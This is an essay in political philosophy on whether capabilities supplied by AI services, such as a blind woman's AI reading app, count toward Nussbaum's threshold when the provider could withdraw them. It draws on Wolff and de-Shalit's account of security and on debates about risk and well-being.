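# Security of capabilities over time and dependence on AI

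## What a capability is and when a threshold counts as met

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives go, and how just a society is, by what people are really able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed it in the 1980s as an alternative to judging lives by income or satisfaction. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum builds on it in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), which sets out a theory of justice in which every person has a claim to a minimum level, or threshold, of certain capabilities, including health, thought and control over one's surroundings. AI systems now supply part of what some people need to reach that threshold, and the company that runs such a system may be free to switch it off. The problem of security over time is whether a person who could lose a capability in this way has met the threshold at all.

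### A blind user and her AI service

Suppose a blind woman does much of her daily business through an AI service on her phone. She photographs a letter from the tax office, and the service reads it to her and answers her questions about it. At the airport, it finds the gate number on a sign. When an official hands her a form, she can find out what is on it without relying on the official to tell her.

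The woman is invented, but blind people already do much of this. In Truthdig's *How the Blind Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a blind writer describes using Be My AI, the photo-description feature of the app Be My Eyes, to read tax documents and find a free stool in a bar. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) records the same feature being used to read signs and gate numbers in airports. Still photographs give poor guidance to someone on the move, but other apps give a running commentary. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps others ‘see’ the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) reports on a 16-year-old from Cairo who followed a safari in Kenya through an app in her smart glasses.

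In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 blind adults, among them a lawyer and a budget manager, to use Be My AI in their everyday lives for ten days. Most exchanges succeeded, although many took several turns and the longest took 21. The failures came from photographs that missed what mattered, limits of the system, and errors. Many participants also used other apps, so they would still have had something to use if they lost Be My AI, unlike the invented woman, who has only one app.

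Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to end a user's permission to use the app "at any time and for any reason". Users agree not to rely on the services or on "their continuation", and not to use the app in place of a white cane or a guide dog, or for medical matters and emergencies. In March 2026, however, Be My Eyes (2026) announced a foundation that is to keep such tools free for blind people and hopes to build an endowment large enough to pay for them for decades. The announcement gives users some reason to expect that the service will continue, but no legal right to its continuation.

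While the service runs, the woman reads, travels and handles her own affairs. We could say that she has these capabilities but might lose them some day, or that she only has the use of them for now. Both descriptions fit everything that happens to her today, but they have different implications for whether anyone still owes her something.

### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or reading a letter. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. Sen illustrates the difference with two people who are equally short of food, one fasting and the other starving. They have the same functioning in nutrition but different capabilities, because the person who is fasting could eat. Nussbaum concludes from the example that freedom to choose is part of what a capability is, and that governments should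 promote capabilities and let adults decide which to use.

An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone has a capability. If the blind woman leaves a letter unopened, she may be unable to read it, or she may know who sent it and not care.

An observer also cannot infer a person's capability from her possessions. In Sen's example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, a bicycle gives most people a means of transport but is no use for transport to a person without legs, even one who is delighted to own it. Writers on the approach use the term "conversion factors" for whatever allows a person to turn a resource into a functioning. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) lists personal factors such as reading skills, social ones such as norms about what girls may do, and environmental ones such as climate.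 A bicycle is far more useful in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in a desert. An AI service for blind people likewise depends on a phone that can run it, a network connection, and a user who has learned to aim a camera at things she cannot see.

### Internal and combined capability

Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities from combined capabilities. Internal capabilities are trained or developed abilities, such as political skill, skill in sewing, or self-confidence. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the social, political and economic conditions in which the person can actually choose to use it. Her main example is political speech. Many societies educate people well enough to speak on political matters but then suppress what they say, so their citizens have the internal capability without the combined one. In other cases, the law allows anyone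 to criticise the government, but a person has never learned to think critically or speak in public. She lacks both capabilities, because the combined capability includes the internal one.

A combined capability includes outside conditions by definition. If a government bans political meetings, every citizen loses a capability, even though their own abilities haven't changed. Nussbaum describes the conditions as political, social and economic, which is broad enough to include tools. Ratti and Graves draw on the philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken to argue that technology can be part of a capability as well as shape the institutions around it. In their view, a capability can be separated from its conditions for analysis, but policymakers have to consider the two together. On this reading, the AI service is part of the blind woman's combined capability to read her post, much as a ramp is part of a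 wheelchair user's capability to enter the library.

The functioning that matters is finding out what the tax office wants and deciding how to respond. The woman uses her own understanding to do this, even if the machine does the reading and she only listens. Sighted readers also need outside help, from printers, postal workers and electric light.

The objection has more force where the AI system does the thinking as well. Suppose a man who cannot follow official letters forwards each one to an AI agent, which answers in his name. Nussbaum holds that a society cannot, conceptually, produce combined capabilities without producing internal ones. By that rule the man has no capability to deal with officials, however good the agent's letters are. She allows a surrogate to exercise some opportunities for people with cognitive disabilities, for instance by voting on their behalf, and even to supply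 part of the internal capability if they cannot develop enough of it themselves. An AI agent might conceivably fill such a role for them, but the allowance does not obviously cover a man who could learn to follow the letters and has never tried. Nussbaum adds that the line between internal and combined capability is not sharp, partly because people can lose an ability they have no opportunity to use.

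An AI-supplied capability is one that a person would lose, or hold at a much lower level, if an AI system stopped working for them. The blind woman's reading is a clear case. Nobody has a good count of such cases. Figures on AI use give only a sense of scale, because most users could presumably still write an email if the service stopped. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. In a December 2025 YouGov survey cited by the American Foundation for the Blind, 70% of American adults had used generative AI in the past year, and half of those had used it at least weekly.

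The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 without. It found that 44% of those with disabilities used AI to describe what a camera or screen shows, compared with 26% of those without. Everyone in the survey already used AI, so the result does not give the share of all disabled people who use it this way. Be My Eyes (2026) reports more than a million blind or low-vision users, out of an estimated 340 million people worldwide with blindness or low vision. Some of those users may only call the app's sighted volunteers and not use its AI.

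### A threshold on each of ten capabilities

Sen gives no definite list of capabilities and sets no threshold, but Nussbaum does both. Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (forming and examining one's own plan of life); affiliation with other people; living in relation to other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that to be even minimally just, a society must bring every citizen above an ample threshold of combined capability in all ten.

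A person must reach the threshold for each capability, and having more than enough of one does not make up for having too little of another. In Nussbaum's example, a citizen whose government violates his constitutional right to religious freedom has a claim against it even if he is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. The government cannot settle that claim with money. When two capabilities conflict, Nussbaum wants to change the circumstances that cause the conflict rather than set a rate of exchange between them. Poor parents in India, for example, may feel they have to keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages. Nussbaum holds that any choice they make then wrongs someone. The state of Kerala changed such circumstances with flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages.

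The level of the thresholds is less settled, and Ratti and Graves complain that the threshold is unclear. Nussbaum leaves the level largely to each nation's political process but asks that it be demanding without being utopian. She thinks only equal shares are adequate for some entitlements, such as votes and religious liberty, while a decent amount may be enough for housing.

The blind woman's service affects at least three of the ten capabilities. Literacy belongs to senses, imagination and thought; moving freely from place to place belongs to bodily integrity; and taking part in politics and seeking work on equal terms belong to control over one's environment. If the company withdrew the service, she might fall below the threshold in all three at once, and her good health and close friendships would not make up for it. A cash payment would help only to the extent that she could use it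 to regain those capabilities, for instance by paying a human reader.

### How long the conditions must last

Nussbaum asks what a person is able to do and to be, in the present tense, and the definition of combined capability does not specify how long the outside conditions have to hold. A few items on her list do involve the future. The first item is being able to live to the end of a life of normal length, and practical reason includes planning one's life. Other capabilities, such as being able to read, play and move about, include no period of time.

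Functionings take time, so the conditions for a capability have to last at least as long as the functioning does. The woman needs a minute or two to hear a letter, perhaps some months to appeal a tax decision, and several years to complete a law degree. If the service is going to end next week, she has the capability to read the letter today, but not the capability to finish the degree using the service.

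Requiring permanence, on the other hand, would be too strict. Illness or war can end almost any capability, so nobody would meet the threshold if conditions had to last forever. The definition doesn't specify how long conditions must last between those limits.

Suppose the company keeps the service going for the rest of the woman's life, although it could have stopped on any day. The conditions lasted as long as she needed them, so judging by what happened, she had the capability to finish her degree all along. It is much less clear that she had it if we judge by what she could count on when she enrolled. Sen defines a person's capability as the combinations of functionings that are feasible for her, which fits either reading. The second reading adds what the political theorists Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call capability security, the degree to which a person can count on keeping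 a capability in the future.

Anyone judging her case therefore needs a reason why the mere possibility of loss should count against a capability that she is using without trouble. If there is such a reason, they must also decide whether security is part of the threshold or a separate good, and how much is enough, given that nobody has complete security. The judgment also depends on facts about who can withdraw the service, whether the company, a government or conceivably the AI system itself, and about how well the woman and those around her could manage without it. Past cases in which people lost a capability they had come to depend on give some evidence of how such losses go and which safeguards work. The answers to these questions can then help in assessing whole futures in which most people might hold many of their capabilities on similar terms.

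## The argument that only a secure capability counts

In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) aim to help governments identify the worst-off people in a society and improve their lives. They argue in the third chapter that having to live with certain risks already makes a person worse off, even if the feared loss never comes. This is a reason to count the possibility of loss against a capability, even one that the person is using without trouble.

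### The freedom to sustain a functioning

They first question the step from functionings to capabilities. That step is usually defended with Sen's contrast between fasting and starving, but well-off people who endanger their health by fasting are rare and hardly concern social policy. The only similar case they can add is George Orwell, who lived among the poor in London and Paris when a telegram could have brought him to the Ritz. They still think governments should look at more than what people achieve, but they object that capability theorists stressed the freedom to achieve functionings and neglected the freedom to sustain them.

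Wolff and de-Shalit make the point with two of Sen's examples. In the Sundarbans, a forest on the southern edge of Bangladesh and West Bengal, very poor people live by collecting wild honey, which sells for a decent price in the city. Royal Bengal tigers also live in the forest and kill some fifty or more people there every year. The other example is Kader Mia (Wolff and de-Shalit spell the name Kedra), a Muslim day labourer in Dhaka, where Sen grew up. In a memoir that Lives Retold reproduces, Sen recalls him coming through the gate with a knife wound in his back. On the way to hospital, Mia kept saying that his wife had warned him to stay out of hostile districts during the riots. He had gone to look for work because his family had nothing to eat, and he died of the wound.

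Sen calls the death a penalty of economic unfreedom. Wolff and de-Shalit add that only the danger from tigers and knifemen distinguishes these people from perhaps hundreds of millions of others. On most days a honey gatherer comes home and feeds his family, and a list of what he achieved that day leaves out the danger he will have to face again tomorrow.

Wolff and de-Shalit count a risk as a disadvantage when people have no reasonable way to avoid it and it is bigger than the risks others face. It can be bigger because the harm is more likely, because the harm is worse, or because the harm would bring further risks. They do not want a life without risk, and they say that the risks of starting a relationship or having a child disadvantage nobody. They add that many people will accept a risk once but want to avoid one that continues. A company's right to close a service at any time creates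 a continuing risk.

Their general claim is that a person's advantage depends partly on her prospect of achieving and sustaining a functioning if she tries. That prospect consists of the probability that she succeeds and what she must sacrifice to have that probability. They chart the level of a functioning and its security separately. They don't multiply the level by the probability of keeping it, because the probabilities are seldom known and because a single figure would hide the difference between a high but insecure income and a lower, safer one.

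### Six effects of living with a risk

Wolff and de-Shalit argue that risk can make a person worse off in six ways. The table shows their examples alongside the case of the blind woman who reads her post through an AI service.

| Effect | Wolff and de-Shalit's example | The blind woman |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | A tenant under permanent threat of eviction may lose her home | The service may end, and she could no longer read her post |
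| Anxiety | The same tenant lives with stress that can damage her health | She worries whenever the company announces a change |
| Costly avoidance, which makes the harm less likely or less severe | Someone who fears an attack in the street always takes a taxi, or stays at home | She pays more for a rival service with a long notice period |
| Costly preparation, which softens the consequences | A worker takes a second job in case illness cuts the family's income | She pays a human reader to be on call |
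| Planning blight | People with uncertain work or housing put off marriage or children | She does not enrol for a law degree |
| Paralysis of the will | Someone with uncertainty in many parts of life stops planning even where planning makes sense | She gives up on plans that have nothing to do with the service |

Only the possible loss does not depend on what the woman believes. If she has never read the terms of service, she does not worry about them, spends nothing on precautions and enrols for the degree. The other five effects can also occur when there is no real risk. If the company had bound itself to run the service for twenty years but nobody had told her, she might still put off the degree, and she would need information rather than a stronger guarantee.

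Wolff and de-Shalit hold that risk is a disadvantage even to people who are unaware of it. They write that Bedouin villagers in the Negev desert, whose wells were contaminated by sewage and chemical waste from settlements and industries to the north, were disadvantaged whether or not they knew of the risks. In Berges's *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (2006), Wolff repeats the claim and concedes that it is controversial. His example is people on temporary contracts, who are worse off than permanent staff even if they earn the same and are never out of work. The example is persuasive, but most temporary workers know that their contracts will end. Some of their disadvantage may come from worry and postponed plans, so the example does not show that an unknown risk is bad in itself.

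The distinction matters because an assessor needs different evidence for different effects. The woman can describe her worries, her precautions and the plans she has dropped. To find out how likely she is to lose the service, an assessor would have to look at the contract, the company's finances and the law.

### Three forms of insecurity

The simplest form of insecurity is a risk to one functioning. Wolff and de-Shalit mention the day labourer and the adjunct professor, who both live under the threat of unemployment. The risk may also spread to other functionings. Anyone who buys food with their wages risks going hungry when their job is at risk.

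The honey gatherers illustrate the remaining form, since they protect their families' nutrition by endangering their own lives. Wolff and de-Shalit call this an inverse cross-category risk, and it differs from the others because the person causes it by trying to protect something else. The Bedouin villagers did not want to leave their homes, and had nowhere to go if they did. To stay, they had to accept contaminated water, and their children had to cross a busy road on the way to school to avoid the polluted gorge. A study of Israel during the economic crisis of 2002–3 gives a less dramatic example. One family in five could not guarantee its children proper nutrition, and 24% of families gave up other basics, such as medical supplies or continuous electricity, to secure their food.

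All three forms can arise from an AI service. The blind woman may lose her means of reading. She may then miss a deadline from the tax office or lose a job that involves paperwork, so the risk spreads to her income and perhaps her housing. She may also create an inverse risk, because she gives up some privacy when she sends a company photographs of her bank statements and medical letters to have them read. The man who forwards his official letters to an AI agent gets his replies written but misses the practice that might have taught him to write them.

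Assessing only whether the woman can read would miss much of this. A person may keep a threatened functioning at a good level by depleting something else, as the Israeli families did, so the damage appears elsewhere. Wolff and de-Shalit add that a further fall is often most likely, and hardest to bear, for people who have least to begin with. For example, someone with few friends loses more when one emigrates than someone with many.

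### Genuine opportunity

In their fourth chapter, Wolff and de-Shalit argue that the word "capability" is too vague because it leaves open what a person must do, or give up, to turn an opportunity into a functioning. They imagine three societies in which citizens can acquire land. In the first, a citizen only has to register for a plot. In the second, citizens must do long and exhausting labour on the land, and in the third, they must save for years to buy it at a high market price. Everyone has some opportunity to own land, but the opportunities are plainly not equally good.

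They therefore distinguish formal from genuine opportunities. A person has a genuine opportunity only if it is reasonable to expect her to take the steps it requires, given the harm they would do to her other functionings. Their example is an unemployed single mother who turns down a badly paid full-time job far from home so that she can take her children to school. She could have taken the job, and so had a formal opportunity to earn her rent. But the job would have put her emotional well-being, her care for her children and possibly her health at risk, so they deny that it was a genuine opportunity. What is reasonable also depends on how well off the person already is, how much her refusal would harm others, and whether she has special obligations. They leave the details to democratic politics.

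The full standard is "genuine opportunity for secure functionings", and both adjectives matter for the blind woman. Suppose the company keeps the service open but raises the price tenfold, and she can pay only by cutting back on food. In a formal sense she can still read her post, but she no longer has a genuine opportunity to do so, because paying for it puts her nutrition at risk.

### Vasanti's two loans

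Nussbaum takes the idea of security from Wolff and de-Shalit and applies it to Vasanti, a poor woman in the Indian state of Gujarat whose story she uses throughout *Creating Capabilities*. After leaving an abusive husband, Vasanti depended on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave her several capabilities connected with health and employment, but none of them was secure, because her brothers could call in the loan whenever they liked or turn her out of the house. Later she had a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA). As long as she had regular work, she could keep up the repayments and save a little money.

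Vasanti could have bought the same things with either loan on the day she received it. But she could lose her brothers' loan because they quarrelled with her or needed the money, whereas she could keep the SEWA loan by doing something largely in her own power. Her security was still incomplete, because a long illness could have stopped her working. The blind woman's position is closer to Vasanti's with her brothers, because under terms like those of Be My Eyes, nothing she does can guarantee that she keeps the service.

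Nussbaum concludes that public policy must give people capabilities they can count on in the future. For each capability, she asks how far it is protected from "the whims of the market or from power politics". She also reports that Wolff and de-Shalit, who worked with new immigrants in Britain and Israel, found that security about the future is overwhelmingly important to people's ability to use and enjoy all their capabilities.

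Security in this sense is objective. Nussbaum treats feeling secure as one part of emotional health, but a government that "bewitches" people into feeling safe has not made them secure. The same must hold for companies. If a company advertises a companion for life to a blind user but guarantees nothing in the contract, she may feel entirely safe and plan accordingly. She would then be less secure than a nervous user who had kept a human reader on call.

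A legal guarantee is also not enough by itself. Nussbaum notes that nations often protect capabilities with a written constitution that is hard to amend, but people benefit from it only if they have access to the courts and good reason to trust the judges. A contract with an AI company would have the same weakness if the user could not afford to enforce it.

### From disadvantage to a threshold

The claim that a person has not reached the threshold unless her capability is secure combines ideas from both books but appears in neither. Wolff and de-Shalit explain why insecurity is a disadvantage, but they set no minimum level of security that everyone must have. Nussbaum supplies the minimum with her threshold for each of the ten central capabilities. Wolff and de-Shalit write mostly of insecure functionings, but they point out that their threatened tenant's problem could be described in Nussbaum's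 terms as losing the capability to find shelter.

The combined argument starts from two premises:

1. Justice requires that everyone reach the threshold in each central capability.
2. A person who cannot count on keeping a capability is worse off with respect to it than someone who can.

The insecure person might be worse off than her neighbour and still be above the threshold, just as someone in a small flat may be adequately housed. So the argument needs the further premise that a serious lack of security is a shortfall in the capability itself and can be large enough to take a person below the threshold.

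Nussbaum's wording leaves that premise open. She writes that Vasanti "had" a range of capabilities while the loan came from her brothers, but that these capabilities were not secure. Taken literally, this means that Vasanti had the capabilities and lacked something else that policy should also have given her. But Nussbaum also makes security part of how a government must deliver each capability, which suggests that a government that delivers one insecurely has not finished its task. The claim that only a secure capability counts is stronger than anything she says in the passage.

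Wolff and de-Shalit would also have reservations about the threshold. They doubt that every functioning has a natural point at which a person has enough. Their main objection, though, is that if bringing people over the threshold takes priority over everything else, a government with scarce money will spend a great deal on someone just below it and neglect others who are far worse off but whom it cannot lift all the way. Adding security to the threshold could make this worse. A government might pay to guarantee a reading service for blind people who already have one, because the guarantee would carry them over the threshold, while other blind people had no service.

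This objection applies less to Nussbaum than to a stricter theorist, because she wants governments to move people closer to the threshold at once, even when they cannot yet bring them above it. Wolff and de-Shalit accept that thresholds can help set minimum standards, and Wolff told Berges that there is a clear and urgent case for lifting people out of absolute deprivation. The two views can therefore be combined if the threshold identifies who has a claim of justice and a comparison of how badly off people are helps decide whom to assist first. A user whose capability is insecure could then have a real claim even if someone with nothing is helped first.

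### When everyone depends on AI

Wolff and de-Shalit are mainly concerned with risks that fall on part of a population. Their definition of disadvantage is comparative, since it describes people who must accept insecurity "in a way that other people do not have to do". The blind woman currently fits this definition, because if AI services stopped tomorrow, her sighted neighbours could still read their letters.

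Suppose instead that in twenty years nearly everyone deals with doctors, officials and employers through AI systems, and that one company could cut them all off. Nearly everyone would then be equally insecure. If disadvantage were purely comparative, the blind woman would no longer be disadvantaged, because her neighbours would be as insecure as she is. That is hard to believe, since her own ability to read would be no more secure than before.

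Wolff and de-Shalit accept that a war or an environmental threat can leave a whole population worse off than it was, but they leave open whether disadvantage is relative to other people, to one's own past or to some absolute standard. Nussbaum's threshold is an absolute standard. It concerns what each person is able to do and be, so everyone can fall below it at once. To cover the case where everyone depends on AI, the argument therefore requires Nussbaum's standard and can take from Wolff and de-Shalit only their account of what insecurity does to people.

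A threshold can be reasonable even if nobody meets it. A critic could object that such a threshold must be too high, and Nussbaum herself does not want a utopian one, but societies may be able to provide more security than any has so far. If a government could protect its citizens with stronger contracts or a public alternative but has not tried, their shared insecurity is no reason to lower the threshold.

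Even if everyone depended on AI, they would also be unlikely to depend on it equally. Wolff and de-Shalit observe that flu kills people who are already sick far more often than people in good health. If an AI system failed for everyone at once, some people would remember how to do the work themselves, and others could pay someone to do it. The blind woman might have neither option. Some people would therefore face much more risk than others, and even the comparative definition would apply to them.

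### Whether dependence on AI is voluntary

Wolff and de-Shalit also restrict their argument to involuntary risks. Someone who takes a risk for the thrill, or in the hope of a greater gain, is not disadvantaged in their sense. Most people who use AI have chosen to, and a company might say that its users accepted the risk of losing the service when they agreed to its terms.

Wolff and de-Shalit count a person as forced to take a risk if she has no reasonable alternative, even if no one uses force against her. Refusing might, for instance, expose her to a greater risk or to certain harm. They draw on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's discussion of workers who take hazardous jobs. The blind woman's alternative is to ask other people to read to her, which may be adequate for a menu but is a poor way to deal with a letter about her debts, or with a form she wants to check because she does not trust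 the official who handed it to her.

Yet she does not use the service reluctantly, and might prefer it even to a human reader provided free by the state. Bornschein examines a definition from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who holds that a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because the alternatives she believes she has are unacceptable. By that definition, the woman uses the service voluntarily, because she would choose it anyway. By Wolff and de-Shalit's definition, she may be forced to use it, because liking the service does not affect whether she has a reasonable alternative.

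The conflict matters less once we separate the service from the risk that comes with it. The woman wants the service but not the clause that lets the company end it. She agrees to the clause because otherwise she would have no service. In the same way, a honey gatherer might love the forest and still face the tigers only because there is no other work. As long as no supplier offers the woman safer terms that she can afford, she takes the risk of withdrawal involuntarily under both definitions.

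Some workers have even less choice about using AI. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some employers require staff to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. But workers who are required to use AI don't necessarily depend on it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped almost exactly at the target, and 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company halved the target, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or unrelated ones made up about nine-tenths of the fall. Employees who send such queries only to meet a target would lose little if the assistant disappeared.

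Workers can also face pressure not to use AI. In *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, Tangermann (2026) describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages. He also reports experiments in which supervisors trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI for a report and only 24% of those who had. Whether a worker has a reasonable alternative to AI evidently depends a good deal on the employer.

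Dependence that began voluntarily may not stay voluntary. A man might start using an AI agent for his tax return to save himself an evening. Ten years later the tax office has closed its telephone line and stopped printing forms, and he has forgotten the rules. Wolff and de-Shalit reject theories that settle such cases by looking for a free choice in the person's past, because they think the search for what was really chosen leads into a "metaphysical swamp". They consider what it is reasonable to expect of the person in his actual circumstances. On that approach, the man's original choice does not settle whether his present risk is voluntary.

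They do not excuse people from every precaution. In one of their examples, someone suspects that a candle is still burning beside a pile of newspapers, doesn't bother to check, and burns down several homes. Being badly off would not free that person from all responsibility. A blind user who could install a second free app in five minutes but never does is exposed to a risk she could easily have reduced. The invented woman has only one app, so this counts against her unless the other apps don't meet her needs or would stop working at the same time as hers.

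Learning to manage without AI usually takes much more than five minutes. Suppose the man who forwards his official letters to the agent could learn to understand them at a free evening class. If his evenings are free, it is reasonable to expect him to go, and his dependence on the agent is largely his own choice. If he works nights or has small children at home, the class may be no more a genuine opportunity for him than the distant job was for the single mother.

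## Deciding whether security belongs inside the threshold

An assessor who agrees that insecurity makes the blind woman worse off still has to decide how to record it. Security could be part of having a capability, so that a woman who cannot count on her reading service lacks the capability to read her post, or has less of it than she seems to. Security could also be a separate good, recorded alongside her ability to read. Or it could be only a means to keeping that ability. A long notice period would then be worth having only because it makes her more likely to still be able to read next year. If the service ran for the rest of her life anyway, she would have lost nothing by not having a notice period.

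The choice depends partly on whether a risk can make a person's life worse even if the loss never happens and the person never learns of it.

### Ava, Bao and Carol

Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, imagines three women whose lives are alike until they turn thirty, when each has a heart scan. Ava's scan shows a defect that gives her a 30% chance of sudden death every year, and her doctors tell her so. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and she hears that she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. Over the next ten years, the three make the same choices and have the same successes and failures, and they all die in a car accident on their fortieth birthdays. Ava and Bao each had less than a 3% chance of surviving the defect that long.

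Ava presumably spent those years in fear, which is enough to make her life worse than Carol's. The dispute is about whether Bao's life was also worse. Herington concludes that it was as good as Carol's, because the defect changed neither what happened to Bao nor how she experienced it.

He limits the question in two ways. He asks how good the lives were once they are over, and grants that anyone choosing between them beforehand has strong reason to prefer Carol's. He also leaves out risks that other people impose. Someone who endangers you may wrong you by failing to treat you as an equal, and he wants to keep judgments about wrongdoing separate from those about well-being. Neither limit fits the blind woman's case, because her assessor has to decide while the service is still running and a company imposes the risk.

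### Why Bao might be worse off

One argument that Bao is worse off appeals to what people want. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein holds that we want to be free of the risk of harm as well as of harm itself. Few drivers, for example, regret paying for safety features they never needed. On her view, a risk therefore sets back our interests even if the harm never occurs.

Herington answers with a dilemma. If people benefit whenever they get what they actually want, they also benefit from satisfied desires that they never learn about. He describes a subway passenger who hopes that an attractive stranger is attracted in return. The stranger is, but neither shows it, and they get off at different stops. Herington finds it implausible that this makes the passenger's life better. The alternative is to count only the desires that people would have if they were fully informed. But a fully informed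 Bao would know that the defect was never going to harm her, so she would have no reason to mind it.

That last step assumes that Bao can know how her future turns out. But Herington treats the future as open, since otherwise every chance would be either zero or one. On Bao's thirtieth birthday, someone who knew everything that could be known would still know only that she had a 30% chance of dying within the year, and would have every reason to want the defect gone. Herington's reply therefore works only for a life that has ended.

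A different argument draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's point that some goods depend on what would happen if things were different. A companion who would drop you if you lost your money is not your friend, even if you stay rich. Perhaps Bao's goods were defective in a similar way, because she could easily have lost them. Herington replies that robustness in Pettit's sense is not the same as security. A man whose fortune is safe can rely on his companions' attention for life, so he has it securely, even though they would desert him if he were poor. Friendship also has to survive only changes in how the other person feels about you, and a heart defect has nothing to do with those feelings.

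This reply is much less help to an AI company. A company that is free to close a service can do so just because it changes its mind, which is the kind of change that concerns Pettit. How likely a supplier is to stop is therefore a separate question from whether depending on its favour is objectionable.

### John's argument from planning

John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, argues that physical security may be part of a person's well-being in the present. He denies that its value lies in freedom from fear, and connects it instead to what creatures with limited knowledge and limited powers need in order to act. Herington reconstructs the argument from three premises:

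1. A person who cannot make reasonable plans is worse off.
2. A person can make reasonable plans only if she can reasonably take it for granted that she will meet her vital needs.
3. A person whose vital needs are in fact at serious risk cannot reasonably take this for granted.

A vital need is something a person must have to function physically at a normal level. A plan is reasonable, in John's sense, only if the beliefs behind it are likely to be true, whether or not the planner can tell. Bao's plans for her forties fail this test, though she doesn't know it.

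Herington objects by adding a fourth woman, Dina, who believes she has the defect even though she doesn't and has plenty of evidence that she is healthy. The table shows where he and John disagree.

| | Has the defect | Believes she has it | Able to plan, for John | Able to plan, for Herington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bao | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Carol | No | No | Yes | Yes |
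| Dina | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Ava and Dina both make only short plans and achieve little. John has to count Dina as better off than Ava, because the facts would justify Dina in making longer plans. Herington thinks this does Dina no good as long as she believes she is about to die.

Herington then considers why planning might be good in itself. It may give people knowledge of what kind of agents they are, or connect their earlier and later selves into one life. Planning is also part of achievement, which is why building a business that earns a million dollars is an achievement but inheriting the money is not. Bao can have all of these goods. The achievement example is less clear than he suggests, because we often think less of a success that depended on luck. But Bao's luck was in staying alive, and anything she built in those ten years came from her own work.

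John's argument would in any case cover only some AI-supplied capabilities. It applies fairly directly to an AI system that controls a diabetic's insulin pump, but not to the blind woman's reading. She could remain in normal physical health without reading any letters from the tax office, so her reading is not a vital need in John's sense, however much depends on it.

### Security in fact, in belief and in feeling

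Herington and John agree about more than the dispute over Bao suggests, and a distinction in Daemen's *Being Sure and Living Well* (2022) helps to show this. A person has security in fact if she is bound to enjoy a good, security in belief if she believes she will enjoy it, and security in feeling if she is free from fear. Each comes in degrees, and someone is fully secure only if she has all three. Herington draws almost the same distinction, but he defines the first two as probabilities and the third as a feeling of calm, not just freedom from fear.

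Daemen agrees with Herington that if someone is bound to have a house next year, the house will benefit her then, but the fact that she is bound to have it does not benefit her today. Herington also thinks that people need to believe they will meet their vital needs in order to plan rationally. Daemen disagrees, because many sensible plans are conditional. Someone can plan to start a family if she finds a caring partner without believing that she will find one, as long as she doesn't believe that she won't.

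A conditional plan can still be a poor choice. The blind woman could enrol for a law degree on condition that her reading service continues, but she would pay the fees and spend years studying before learning whether the condition held. Planning blight can therefore affect people who have no trouble making conditional plans.

For Daemen, the main benefit of believing that one will keep a good is efficiency. The belief spares people the burdensome precautions that Wolff and de-Shalit describe, and lets them prepare to make the most of the good. They get the full benefit only if the belief is true. Someone who is confident of lifelong health and buys no insurance saves the premiums, but may be unable to pay for treatment if she falls ill. Likewise, a blind user who trusts her service completely might save hours of practice by letting her braille lapse, but then be unable to fall back on it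 if the service closes.

Daemen thinks more security is not always better. For example, Daemen once shared a house with twelve other students. It was a very good place to live at the time, but being bound to live there after graduating would have been a misfortune. Daemen notes that the problem disappears if the security applies to the option of living there. Capabilities are options, so guaranteeing that the blind woman can keep using her service need not tie her to it.

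The distinction narrows the dispute between John and Herington to whether facts a person is unaware of affect her well-being now. Neither denies that such facts affect what she will have later, or that her beliefs and fears affect how she lives now. If Herington is right, a company could improve the blind woman's present life as much by reassuring her as by giving her a firm contract. But reassurance alone would not make her secure in Nussbaum's objective sense.

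### Risk and self-respect

A known risk can harm people in ways besides frightening them and making them abandon plans. *Risk and self-respect* (Baderin and Barnes, 2017) examines the political philosopher John Tomasi's claim that people need some experience of economic risk in order to respect themselves. The study used answers from about 4,000 working people in the 2011 Health Survey for England. It counted respondents as having self-respect if they often or always felt good about themselves, useful, confident and able to deal with problems. The higher people put their chance of losing their job within a year, the less likely they were to have self-respect.

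People with little self-respect may simply expect the worst. To guard against this, Baderin and Barnes also looked at unemployment rates for people of the same gender and occupation as each respondent. They looked at how specialised each respondent's skills were too, because specialised workers lose more income if their industry declines. Both measures gave the same result, though the effect of specialised skills was smaller. In another survey, which followed the same people over several years, respondents were less likely to report self-respect when their risk of unemployment was higher.

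The harm occurred almost entirely among people who put their chance of losing their job at 30% or more. Below that the effect was about zero, and risk did not improve self-respect at any level. Economic risk went with lower self-respect even among people who said they enjoyed taking risks. Skydivers and others who seek out danger report gains in confidence, but they choose the risk, face it outside their everyday lives and feel they can control it. The blind woman uses her service every day and has no control over whether the company keeps it open.

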